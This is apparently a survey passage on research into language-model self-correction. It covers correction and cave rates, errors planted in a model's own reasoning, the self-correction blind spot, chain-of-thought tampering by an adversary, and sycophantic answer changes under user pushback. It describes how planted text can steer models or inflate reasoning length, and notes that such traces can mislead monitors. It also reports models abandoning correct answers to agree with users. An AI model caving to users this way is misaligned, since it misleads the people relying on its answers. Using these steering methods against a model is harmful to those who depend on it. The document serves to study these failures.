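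CorrectBench also measured correction and cave rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using right and wrong drafts collected from several models. In one method, Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them, and then revises. With this method, Claude corrected 31.6% of wrong drafts on GPQA and 52.1% on HotpotQA, but made 8.1% and 6.7% of right drafts wrong. If those rates held for Claude's own answers, revision would add about 19 points on GPQA, despite the lower correction rate, because only 32% of its first answers were right. It would add almost nothing on HotpotQA, where 88% were right.

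### Detecting, locating and fixing errors

When a self-critique loop fails to fix an answer, the model may have missed the error, looked for it in the wrong place or found no better solution. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, January 2026) tested error detection, location and correction separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The models tested, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a DeepSeek chat model, were already old at the time. The tests used only answers the models had gotten wrong, so the results give correction rates but not cave rates, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer.

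| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 66.4% | 70.4% | 94.0% |
| Wrong answers tested | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Recognised as wrong | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Fixed, no hint | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| Fixed, given the model's own guess at the faulty step | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |
| Fixed within three rounds | 67.9% | 60.8% | 20.0% |

GPT-3.5 recognised eight times as many of its errors as Claude 3 Haiku but fixed slightly fewer. A model can evidently correct an answer by solving the problem again, without first recognising the error. The recognition test also included only wrong answers, so it can't distinguish a model that detects errors from one that calls most answers wrong.

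The two weaker models were roughly half as successful when given their own guesses about where the error was. Li reports that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8. A wrong guess may have drawn a model's attention to a correct step, so a critic that misplaces an error can do harm even without an adversary.

The strongest model, DeepSeek, had the lowest correction rate, which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 6% to 35%. The intervals for the other two models, 20–34% and 22–37%, fall almost entirely within that range. Even if the difference is real, the correction rate alone doesn't show whether revision helps a strong model, because revision can also make correct answers wrong. At 94% accuracy and a correction rate of 16.7%, revision lowers accuracy once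 the cave rate, the share of correct answers changed to wrong ones, exceeds about 1.1%.

### A task with many possible answers

All these tests had one right answer or an explicit rule for checking. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, October 2025) gave eight models the more open task of writing new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? People tend to say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

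In each session, a model had to produce four clear items, each with one right answer and a tempting wrong one, without copying a known test item. In one version the model had to invent the items, and in the other it had to find trick questions elsewhere. Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any judge found a violation. The model that produced the items then explained each failure, wrote itself advice and tried again.

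The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. Failed retries broke the same kind of rule as before 85.4% of the time. A few faults accounted for most failures, so many repeats would be expected by chance. To estimate the chance rate, Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the observed faults within each type of task and reflection prompt, which gave an expected repeat rate of 74.7%. The excess of about 11 points is a better measure of persistence than the 85.4% figure.

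A simple calculation supports their view that much of the gain came from having another chance. If every retry had the same 23% chance of success as a first attempt, retrying the 77% that failed would bring the total to about 41%, close to the 44% observed. But reflection came in slightly below this estimate when models had to invent items (28% against a predicted 31%) and well above it when they had to find existing trick questions (60% against 49%). Reflection may therefore have done more than give models another try when they could use existing material.

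The judges told the model which items had failed, so this was not fully intrinsic self-correction. Valid items never went back for revision, so the score could not fall. The judging was also noisy, with only moderate agreement between the judges and human raters (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Testing the explanations

The best-supported explanation for why self-correction helps more on some tasks than others is how easy the answers are to check. Stav and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate the 23 BBEH tasks on how easy their answers were to verify and how much reasoning the tasks needed. The gain from self-correction, averaged over the five tested models, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning needed. The gain was almost uncorrelated with first-answer accuracy (0.05), so the ratings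 were not just a proxy for difficulty.

A rank correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation in ranks, and averaging over models tends to strengthen such correlations. For individual models, the correlation with verification ranged from 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic-grid puzzles, which the judges rated below average for ease of checking. The task they rated easiest to check, finding the first mistake in someone else's reasoning about a sequence of brackets, gained only 3.1 points. Movie recommendations scored low on both ratings and lost 4.3 points.

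A model may also fail to check its answer even when the task can be checked. Models in the open-ended study could list existing test items when asked, yet they kept copying them. In one trace, o4-mini wrote that a well-known puzzle was not part of the test, reproduced it, and made the same mistake on the retry. The SAT prompt listed each step of the check, which could explain some of the difference between the two results, but nobody has varied that instruction while keeping the task fixed.

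Li attributes the paradox to stronger models making deeper errors. By the models' own labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. But Claude 3 Haiku had more of these deeper errors than GPT-3.5 (63% against 38%) and still fixed a slightly larger share of its errors. The labels are also doubtful, since they come from models that could not reliably find their own errors.

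The 2026 results from Stav and colleagues provide a broader test of whether errors become harder to repair as models improve. If they did, the correction rate should fall as first-answer accuracy rises. On SAT it mostly rises, from 50% for the weakest model to 100% for the strongest, although the strongest made only seven errors. There is no clear fall on HLE or multiple-choice BBEH. The strongest model has the lowest rate only on short-answer BBEH. A simpler explanation for Li's result is selection, since a model that gets 94% of questions right has mostly hard ones left, and perhaps a few with a faulty answer key. Comparing the two models on the questions that both got wrong would separate this effect from a real difference in how they revise.

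The third explanation is that reasoning models have already checked their work, so another revision has little to fix. In CorrectBench, DeepSeek-V3 gained almost nothing from extra correction, which Tie and colleagues attribute to checking habits it acquired from DeepSeek-R1. But it also began with 95.1% on GSM8K and 91.7% on HumanEval, which left little room to improve. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that began with only 63.4% on GSM8K, gained on most of the datasets. These results fit a limit set by high starting accuracy better than a general effect of reasoning.

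*First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that over 90% of the reflections in their reasoning traces kept the existing answer. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Because one trace can contain many reflections, these figures don't show the share of problems corrected. Still, frequent checking in a trace is poor evidence that the model has fixed its mistakes.

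Some repairable errors remain after the reasoning trace ends. In Zhang's study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27% of its errors on GSM8K and broke 2.5% of its right answers. That puts its break-even accuracy at 91.5%, just below its starting accuracy of 92.5%. Zhang cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. In the open-ended study, models marketed for extended reasoning gained no more from reflection than the others. A direct test of the explanation would require one model to revise the same drafts with reasoning switched on and then off.

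### Why both general claims are too broad

The claim that self-correction does not work was fairly accurate for prompted models on reasoning questions in 2023. It does not hold in general, because a model that fails to find its errors may still be able to repair them once they are located, and training can improve self-correction. Kumar and colleagues trained a model so that revising its answers on MATH raised accuracy instead of lowering it, with no outside feedback at test time.

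The claim that self-correction works has the opposite problem, because a higher final score can come from a leaked answer, a poor first prompt or an extra guess. The score also doesn't show how many correct answers became wrong during revision. Revision raised Haiku's score on HLE, but a user who needs correct answers to stay correct has little reason to want it.

For an experiment on steering, the cave rate in the neutral re-ask matters more than the sign of the average, because the neutral rate limits how much damage an adversary can add. Haiku abandoned 77% of its right answers on HLE without interference, so a false critique could raise its cave rate by at most 23 percentage points. On SAT, Haiku abandoned none, so the same critique could raise the rate by up to 100 points. A benchmark that ranked models only by this increase could therefore rate the least stable models as the most resistant.

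## Errors planted in the model's own answer or reasoning

A model that leaves a mistake in its draft may lack the knowledge to see it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. These two cases are hard to tell apart when the mistake is natural, because models mostly make such mistakes on questions that are difficult for them. Experimenters therefore insert a false step into the model's text and let the model continue, though outsiders can rarely do this.

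### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) compared two conditions. In the first, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the second, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues its own turn, which already begins with the same wrong answer. If a model corrects a user who says that 1 + 1 = 3 but leaves the same error uncorrected in its own turn, the failure is evidently not due to an inability to add.

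Let *P*ᵤ be the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message, and *P*ₘ the share when it is in the model's own turn. The blind spot is

*B* = 1 − *P*ₘ/*P*ᵤ

The blind spot *B* is 0 if a model recovers equally often in both conditions and 1 if it corrects only the user's errors. Tsui also sets *B* to 0 if *P*ᵤ is 0.

The benchmark has three datasets. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. For the second, GPT-4.1 rewrote the solutions to 1,313 GSM8K problems so that one mistake led to a wrong result. The third has 448 solutions containing real errors made by a language model, taken from PRM800K, a collection of mathematical reasoning. The table gives the average share of correct final answers for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training.

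| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models recovered from errors in their own turn only about a third as often as from the same errors in the user's message. Models did not always recover more often on easier questions. Llama 4 Scout recovered on 97.6% of the trivial questions, but Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered on 0.4% of them and on 25.4% of the PRM800K problems. Most closed models don't let users write the start of the model's answer, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly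 when the error was in the user's message, and 42.7% when the error was in its own turn.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to roughly 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words contains information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of the errors. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment measures only how well models correct errors. A word that prompts a model to reconsider may also make it abandon right answers, as the error-seeking prompt did in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Testing this would require adding "Wait" to correct drafts too.

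### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common instruction-training datasets, the median example contains none of the words that usually introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets of reasoning-model text, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. These counts are a rough guide, since reasoning traces are much longer and the list of words counted includes ordinary ones such as "But" and "No".

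A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% outside mathematics, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the GSM8K solutions, recovery from errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while recovery from errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The fall also shrinks the blind spot, because *P*ᵤ is the denominator, but it accounts for only a small part of the change.

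Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own turn with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. Training a model to check its work may therefore have little effect in a mode where the model doesn't write out its checks.

Tsui also examined the internal activations of two small models. For each, Tsui computed the average difference in activations between the two conditions and shifted the activations toward the condition in which the user had made the error. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised recovery on the GSM8K solutions from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it probably works in another way. The experiment cannot show whether a model responds to who wrote the error or to where the error appears, because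 moving the text changes both.

A self-critique loop like Self-Refine passes the draft to a new call to assess, which resembles Tsui's first condition more than the second. The blind spot is a greater concern when a model drafts and checks its answer in one continuous text. Tsui suggests that passing one model's output to another as input may remove part of the blind spot.

### Errors the models made themselves

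The planted errors are mostly ones the model would not have made, so the blind spot may be weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. Tsui tested this with errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made naturally and left uncorrected. Because the errors were chosen this way, recovery in the model's own turn is zero by definition and the formula is uninformative. The useful figure is the correction rate when the errors appear in the user's message, which was only 4.3% to 10.8%, in samples of 76 to 274 errors. Leaving out the two hardest competition sets from one source raised that source's range from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

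Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the planted GSM8K errors in the user's message, but only 4.3% and 9.9% of its own mathematical errors in the two natural collections. The natural errors came partly from harder problems, but the gap is too large to ignore. Presenting the text as someone else's did not help with about nine in ten natural errors. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of a model's mistakes that it could have fixed.

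Tsui accepts this but replies that planted errors are meant to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge, which natural errors mix together, and that the size of the blind spot is specific to that controlled design. Tsui treats the figure from natural errors as a lower bound on errors the model had the knowledge to catch, since failing to correct an error in the user's message doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing. The reply is a sound defence of the method, but the lower bound is less secure because a model that solves the problem again may reach the right answer by luck. Estimating how often that happens would require re-asking the question neutrally.

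The objection also matters less for steering than for ordinary reliability, because an adversary chooses which error to plant and has no reason to choose one the model would have made anyway. If the model then fails to use relevant information it has learned, it could wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right.

### Interventions in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write far more text before answering, which gives an error more room to spread and the model more chances to catch it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own correct trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through, made a change there, and had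 the model continue eight times.

They made seven kinds of change:

- Two were meant to be harmless: a correct next step from another model, and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
- Two added noise: random characters, and a paragraph from Wikipedia, much as an irrelevant tool result might.
- Three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a line of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

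The main score counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. In most cases the models recovered almost completely, and changes made earlier in the trace did more harm. On the logic problems, after a wrong step 30% of the way through, eight of the models still got 94% to nearly 100% of continuations right, while the smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, got 63.4%. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, the smallest model fell to 45.6%, while QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed at 99.1%.

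Recovery depended more on the model that continued the trace than on the model that wrote it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued altered traces from the smallest model. The smallest model recovered on 67.1% when it continued altered traces from QwQ-32B, only slightly more than the 65.3% with its own traces.

### Expressions of doubt

After most interventions, the models began to question what they had just read. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label sentences that expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. Such sentences made up 15.3% of the sentences in undisturbed traces. The share rose sharply after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences.

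Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in this more assertive style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they added. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Text can therefore make a model less careful even if it contains no false statement.

There is weaker evidence that accuracy fell because paraphrasing removed doubt from the traces. Paraphrasing rewrote the whole trace up to the cut, while the other changes affected only the last step, and GPT-5.1 judged that 2% to 8% of the paraphrases did not preserve the reasoning. Traces that reached the right answer also contained only slightly more doubt than those that failed.

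Adding "Wait" after the change tests the explanation more directly. On the logic problems, it raised recovery after a paraphrase by 3.0 points at the earliest cut and by 0.2 at the latest. After a wrong step, it raised recovery by less than 1 point at every cut. These gains are far smaller than those in Tsui's experiment, probably because these models usually begin checking without the added word. The largest gain, 20.5 points, came after an early digression to another topic.

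Recovery can also make traces much longer. Models wrote so much after an inserted Wikipedia paragraph that total length rose by more than 200% on average at every cut, and by 665% in the smallest model. A wrong step lengthened the traces of eight models by 9% to 32%. It lengthened those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus by 390%, but a correct step lengthened them by 404%, so the interruption rather than the error seems to have caused the increase. An adversary could therefore waste time or money without changing any answer, and a test for this needs a harmless change, such as the correct step, as a control.

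### Finding the wrong step

BIG-Bench Mistake, which Tyen and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a model can identify the first incorrect step in a chain of reasoning. Reaching the right answer doesn't show that a model can do this. Von Recum and colleagues ran the test on a range of models, and the table shows some of their results as percentages of errors correctly located.

| Model | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Sorting words |
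|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.7 | 30.1 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 25.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

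Reasoning models generally did much better than GPT-4, even without the worked examples GPT-4 received. But the two R1-Distill models in the table located fewer errors than GPT-4 in logical deduction and word sorting. Reasoning seems to help mainly on some tasks. Of the two Qwen3 models, which are the same size, the Thinking version did far better on word sorting but almost the same on arithmetic.

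R1-Distill-Qwen-14B located only 30.1% of the errors in logical deduction. But in the logic experiment, on problems it had already solved, it reached the right answer in 98.4% of continuations after a planted wrong step. As in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, repairing an answer did not depend on identifying the error.

### Why other studies find more fragility

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (February 2026), Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues found almost the opposite result to von Recum and colleagues. They took GSM8K problems that a model had solved in all four attempts and cut its correct trace at the start or 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. They then replaced the next stretch with a coherent but misleading version written by GPT-5. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters reached the right answer only 12.4% to 14.7% of the time. The paper also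 cites a 2025 study by Li and Goyal in which a short corrupted passage made strong mathematics models fail on questions they had previously answered correctly.

Both 2026 studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It got 63.4% of continuations right after one wrong step on the logic problems, but only 12.4% in the GSM8K test. The most likely reason for the gap is the planted text. Von Recum and colleagues added a single step from Qwen2.5-32B, whereas the GPT-5 text in the GSM8K test replaced about a tenth of the trace and could include several steps that agreed with one another. A longer, consistent passage leaves fewer contradictions to notice. But the studies also differ in subject, in the model that wrote the error and in where they cut the trace, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

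Three studies planted errors in GSM8K solutions and tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has no special reasoning training. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, September 2026) changed a number or an operation in one step of the model's own solution, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 12.4% of cases. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, March 2026) gave the model the first steps of a reference solution with one false equation, and accuracy fell from 96% to 61%. Tsui planted a solution that already carried the mistake through to a wrong result, and the model recovered only 1.9% of the time.

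Selection explains some of this spread, because only Jia and Mu restricted the test to problems the model had solved. It can't explain most of the spread, because Llama completed 96% of the correct partial solutions in the second study, and in Tsui's study it corrected 65.2% of the errors when they were in the user's message. The rest plausibly depends on how much work the planted text leaves to do. A model that still has to do several calculations can return to the question and get them right, but a model given a finished solution may not calculate anything.

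#### Difficulty and selection

Problem difficulty also affects how often a planted error leads to a wrong answer, even when the model has solved every problem beforehand. Jia and Mu planted numerical errors in Gemma-2-9B's reasoning, which led to wrong final answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. Changing the size of the error changed the rate by no more than 4 percentage points within either set.

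The rates for errors expressed in words were 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high. Human annotators checked a random sample of those cases and counted 24% as following the planted error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, largely because the software had misread answers given as words or letters. The arithmetic answers are whole numbers, which are easier to score, but the annotators did not check them.

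Problem selection affects how to read the near-complete recovery that von Recum and colleagues found. They kept only problems that all nine of their models had solved. One of those models had just 1.5 billion parameters, so the problems were probably easy for the 32-billion-parameter models. This selection means that a simple lack of ability can't explain a failure to recover, but it also removes the problems on which a planted error would do the most harm. Li and colleagues also selected solvable problems and found low recovery, so such selection does not guarantee high recovery.

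The studies agree more on the effect of an error's position. An early error leaves more steps that can depend on it. Across all of Jia and Mu's tests with Gemma, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

#### Reasoning training and newer models

Reasoning training helps in several of these set-ups. R1-Distill-Llama-8B shares a base model with Llama 3.1 8B but learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. It recovered from the errors in 59.9% of Tsui's GSM8K solutions, compared with 1.9% for Llama. Jia and Mu found that planted errors led R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to a wrong answer in 16.8% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 65.5% for Llama. They kept only the longer explanations from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the exact gap is uncertain. The models Li and colleagues tested were also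 reasoning models, so this training evidently doesn't protect against every kind of planted text.

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models, including several from late 2025. A false equation lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, but most of the loss came from small models. Ministral 3B lost 58 points and Gemma 3 4B lost 56. GPT 5.2 lost 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained 1. With 100 problems per model, differences of a few points may be chance. These school problems are also easy for the strongest models, so the results don't show how those models would handle a planted error in a problem near the limit of their ability.

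#### Ignoring an error and noticing it

Models can respond to a planted error in quite different ways and still reach the right final answer. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a false calculation and called it a typo, while Mistral Large said it would correct any mistakes and recalculated without saying which step was wrong. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify Gemma's continuations on GSM8K. It found an explicit correction in only 1.6% of them, while in 94.5% Gemma reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Whether a continuation was classified as ignoring or correcting the error depended heavily on the classifier's instructions, but the number of wrong answers did not.

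The difference may not matter to a user who only needs the answer, but it matters to someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning traces, because a trace can contain a false step that had no influence on the answer. These experiments also provide limited evidence about steering, because they mostly score whether the final answer is right, not whether it is the one the planted error points to. Jia and Mu come closest to measuring this. They found that continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the words found only in the planted step, which suggests the models had taken up the error and were not merely distracted.

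### Training on planted errors

If models rarely see errors and corrections in training, the obvious remedy is to include more of them. Li and colleagues developed GASP, a method in which one model introduces errors into its own correct traces and learns to reach the right answer despite them. Training uses only problems the model already solves reliably, and the reward depends on the final answer.

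At first the model almost never recovers, so there are few successes to reinforce. If each attempt has a chance *p* of recovering, the chance of at least one success in *G* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ, which is under 8% when *p* is 1% and *G* is eight. GASP therefore shows the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side and has it write a short repair. The model is then trained to produce that repair when it sees only the corrupted passage.

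In the GPT-5 test, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's recovery rose from 12.4% to 34.4% after training without the repairs, to 52.7% after training with repairs written by GPT-5, and to 95.6% after training with its own repairs. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 14.7%, 44.4%, 66.9% and 98.7%. A different model wrote the test errors, so the gain is not just familiarity with the model's own planted errors. The models' own repairs worked better, probably because they were closer to what the models would naturally write, so learning them required smaller changes. Accuracy on undisturbed GSM8K problems also improved, from 58.7% to 70.3% for the smaller model and from 84.9% to 93.7% for the larger.

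It carried over much less well to natural mistakes. When the models had to revise their own wrong answers to GSM8K problems, the smaller one corrected 0.2% of them before training and 6.1% after. The larger one corrected 4.2% before and 10.7% after. Many of these mistakes may have been beyond the models' knowledge, a problem that also limits the interpretation of Tsui's natural errors.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues examined the transfer problem on simpler tasks in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025). They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the statement and the correction but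 not the error.

They then cut off reasoning immediately after an error and checked whether the model flagged it. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural errors made by a version of the same model trained on clean examples. On multiplication, gemma-3 flagged 83% of the artificial errors and 20% of the natural ones. Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

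The artificial errors covered the kinds of mistake that models make. For 95% to 99% of the natural multiplication errors tested, the same wrong step appeared at least once among 10,000 artificial ones generated for that point. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context matters, because a model makes a natural error where it already assigns a high probability to the wrong step. This would also explain why models often flagged an error without correcting it. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When a model flagged an error but failed to fix it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

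## Pushback from the user

Any user can act as the critic by telling a model that its answer is wrong, whereas few people can plant an error in the model's own text. The user's critique may contain no reasons, and the user can send the same one whether the answer is right or wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy, adopting a user's view because the user holds it, was common among the AI assistants of the time. The paper traced it partly to preference training, in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. People, and models trained to predict their ratings, often preferred well-written responses that agreed with the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that this became the usual explanation, although researchers had rarely tested it against earlier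 stages of training.

Also in 2023, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged the answers of ten models in the FlipFlop experiment. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* that the models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "Are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by 17% on average. Huang and Zhang list FlipFlop among the experiments that had no matched run without the objection, so the models might have made some of those reversals anyway.

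### A bare challenge, with short and long replies

Lee tested four open models in November 2026: OLMo-2 7B and three sizes of Qwen3, with Qwen's thinking mode switched off. The four-option questions came from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model first chose an option without writing any reasoning. The user then said the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, without giving a reason or an alternative. The model could reply in a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing again. Lee read both choices from the probabilities the model gave to the four letters, which avoids errors in extracting an answer from free text.

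| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | First accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
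| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

On the 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-4B caved on about 55 right answers and corrected 42 wrong ones when its replies were short. With long replies, it caved on about 90 and corrected 147, so corrections increased three times as much as caves. The three gains for Qwen with long replies are statistically significant, and so is the loss for Qwen3-8B with short ones. The other changes could be due to chance. OLMo's estimated loss on ARC is consistent with the break-even rule, since its starting accuracy of 76.6% was slightly above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%.

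The short limits often stopped a model in the middle of its reasoning. At 256 tokens, 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies were incomplete. In that run the complete replies corrected 46.7% of wrong answers and the incomplete ones 19.3%. Replies may be longer on harder questions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one in the table, which uses the same questions at both limits.

The gain may come mostly from the reasoning rather than the challenge. Because the models gave their first answers without reasoning, the long reply was their first chance to work through the question. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that an apparent gain from reflection disappeared once the first prompt described the task in full, and something similar could be happening here. Asking the question again neutrally, with the same 1,024 tokens, would separate the two effects, but Lee's experiment doesn't include this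 control. Without it, the cave rates also don't measure how many right answers the models abandoned because the user doubted them.

Uncertainty explains only some of the cases in which models give in. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had rated at least 90% probable. Lee cautions that the models had at most 8 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and that the experiment used only multiple-choice questions and one wording of the challenge.

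### A challenge that supplies an answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, October 2026) separates what a user does in a reply, such as asking again or objecting, from any answer the reply contains. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then followed these same first answers with different user messages. The percentages below are calculated from Tran's counts.

| User's message | Right answers broken (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
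|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again, with advice to change only if sure | 5 (4%) | 0 | 57.0% |
| Asks again, with no advice | 12 (10%) | 4 (5%) | 55.5% |
| Says the answer is right | 8 (7%) | 2 (2%) | 56.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 71 (60%) | 12 (15%) | 30.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 (65%) | 1 (1%) | 21.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 30 (25%) | 0 | 44.5% |
| States the right answer | 10 (8%) | 57 (70%) | 83.0% |
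| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 15 (13%) | 65 (80%) | 84.5% |

When the user suggests the correct answer, some answers that were already right are scored as having become wrong. Most of these cases are scoring errors, because a looser check had already matched the first answer to the suggested one.

The plain request to answer again is the closest to neutral, since the longer request discourages changes. Compared with it, bare doubt raised the cave rate by 50 points and a stated wrong answer by 55. Tran concludes that the supplied answer persuades the model, not the objection. That fits the repairs well, but bare doubt broke nearly as many right answers as a wrong suggestion did. Doubt can disrupt a model's answers, but an adversary who wants a particular answer has to name it.

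Messages that objected to the model's answer and named a wrong one did less damage than messages that only named the wrong answer. An open objection may prompt the model to defend its answer, but the messages also differed in other wording, which could explain the result.

The other models in the main comparison, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters, corrected at least four times as many errors when the user's message contained the right answer as when the user asked again. Phi-4 was unusually selective on the trivia questions. It gave up only 8 of about 140 right answers when the user objected and named a wrong one, but corrected 50 of about 60 wrong answers when the user supplied the right one.

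Errors that remained after the model was asked once more were hard to correct without new information. Of 81 such errors in Qwen2.5-7B, asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two, and starting a fresh conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them. Sentences retrieved from documents helped mainly when they contained the answer. In four models, sentences without it corrected at most 12% of persistent errors and made 22% to 70% of the right answers wrong.

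### Why the two studies disagree

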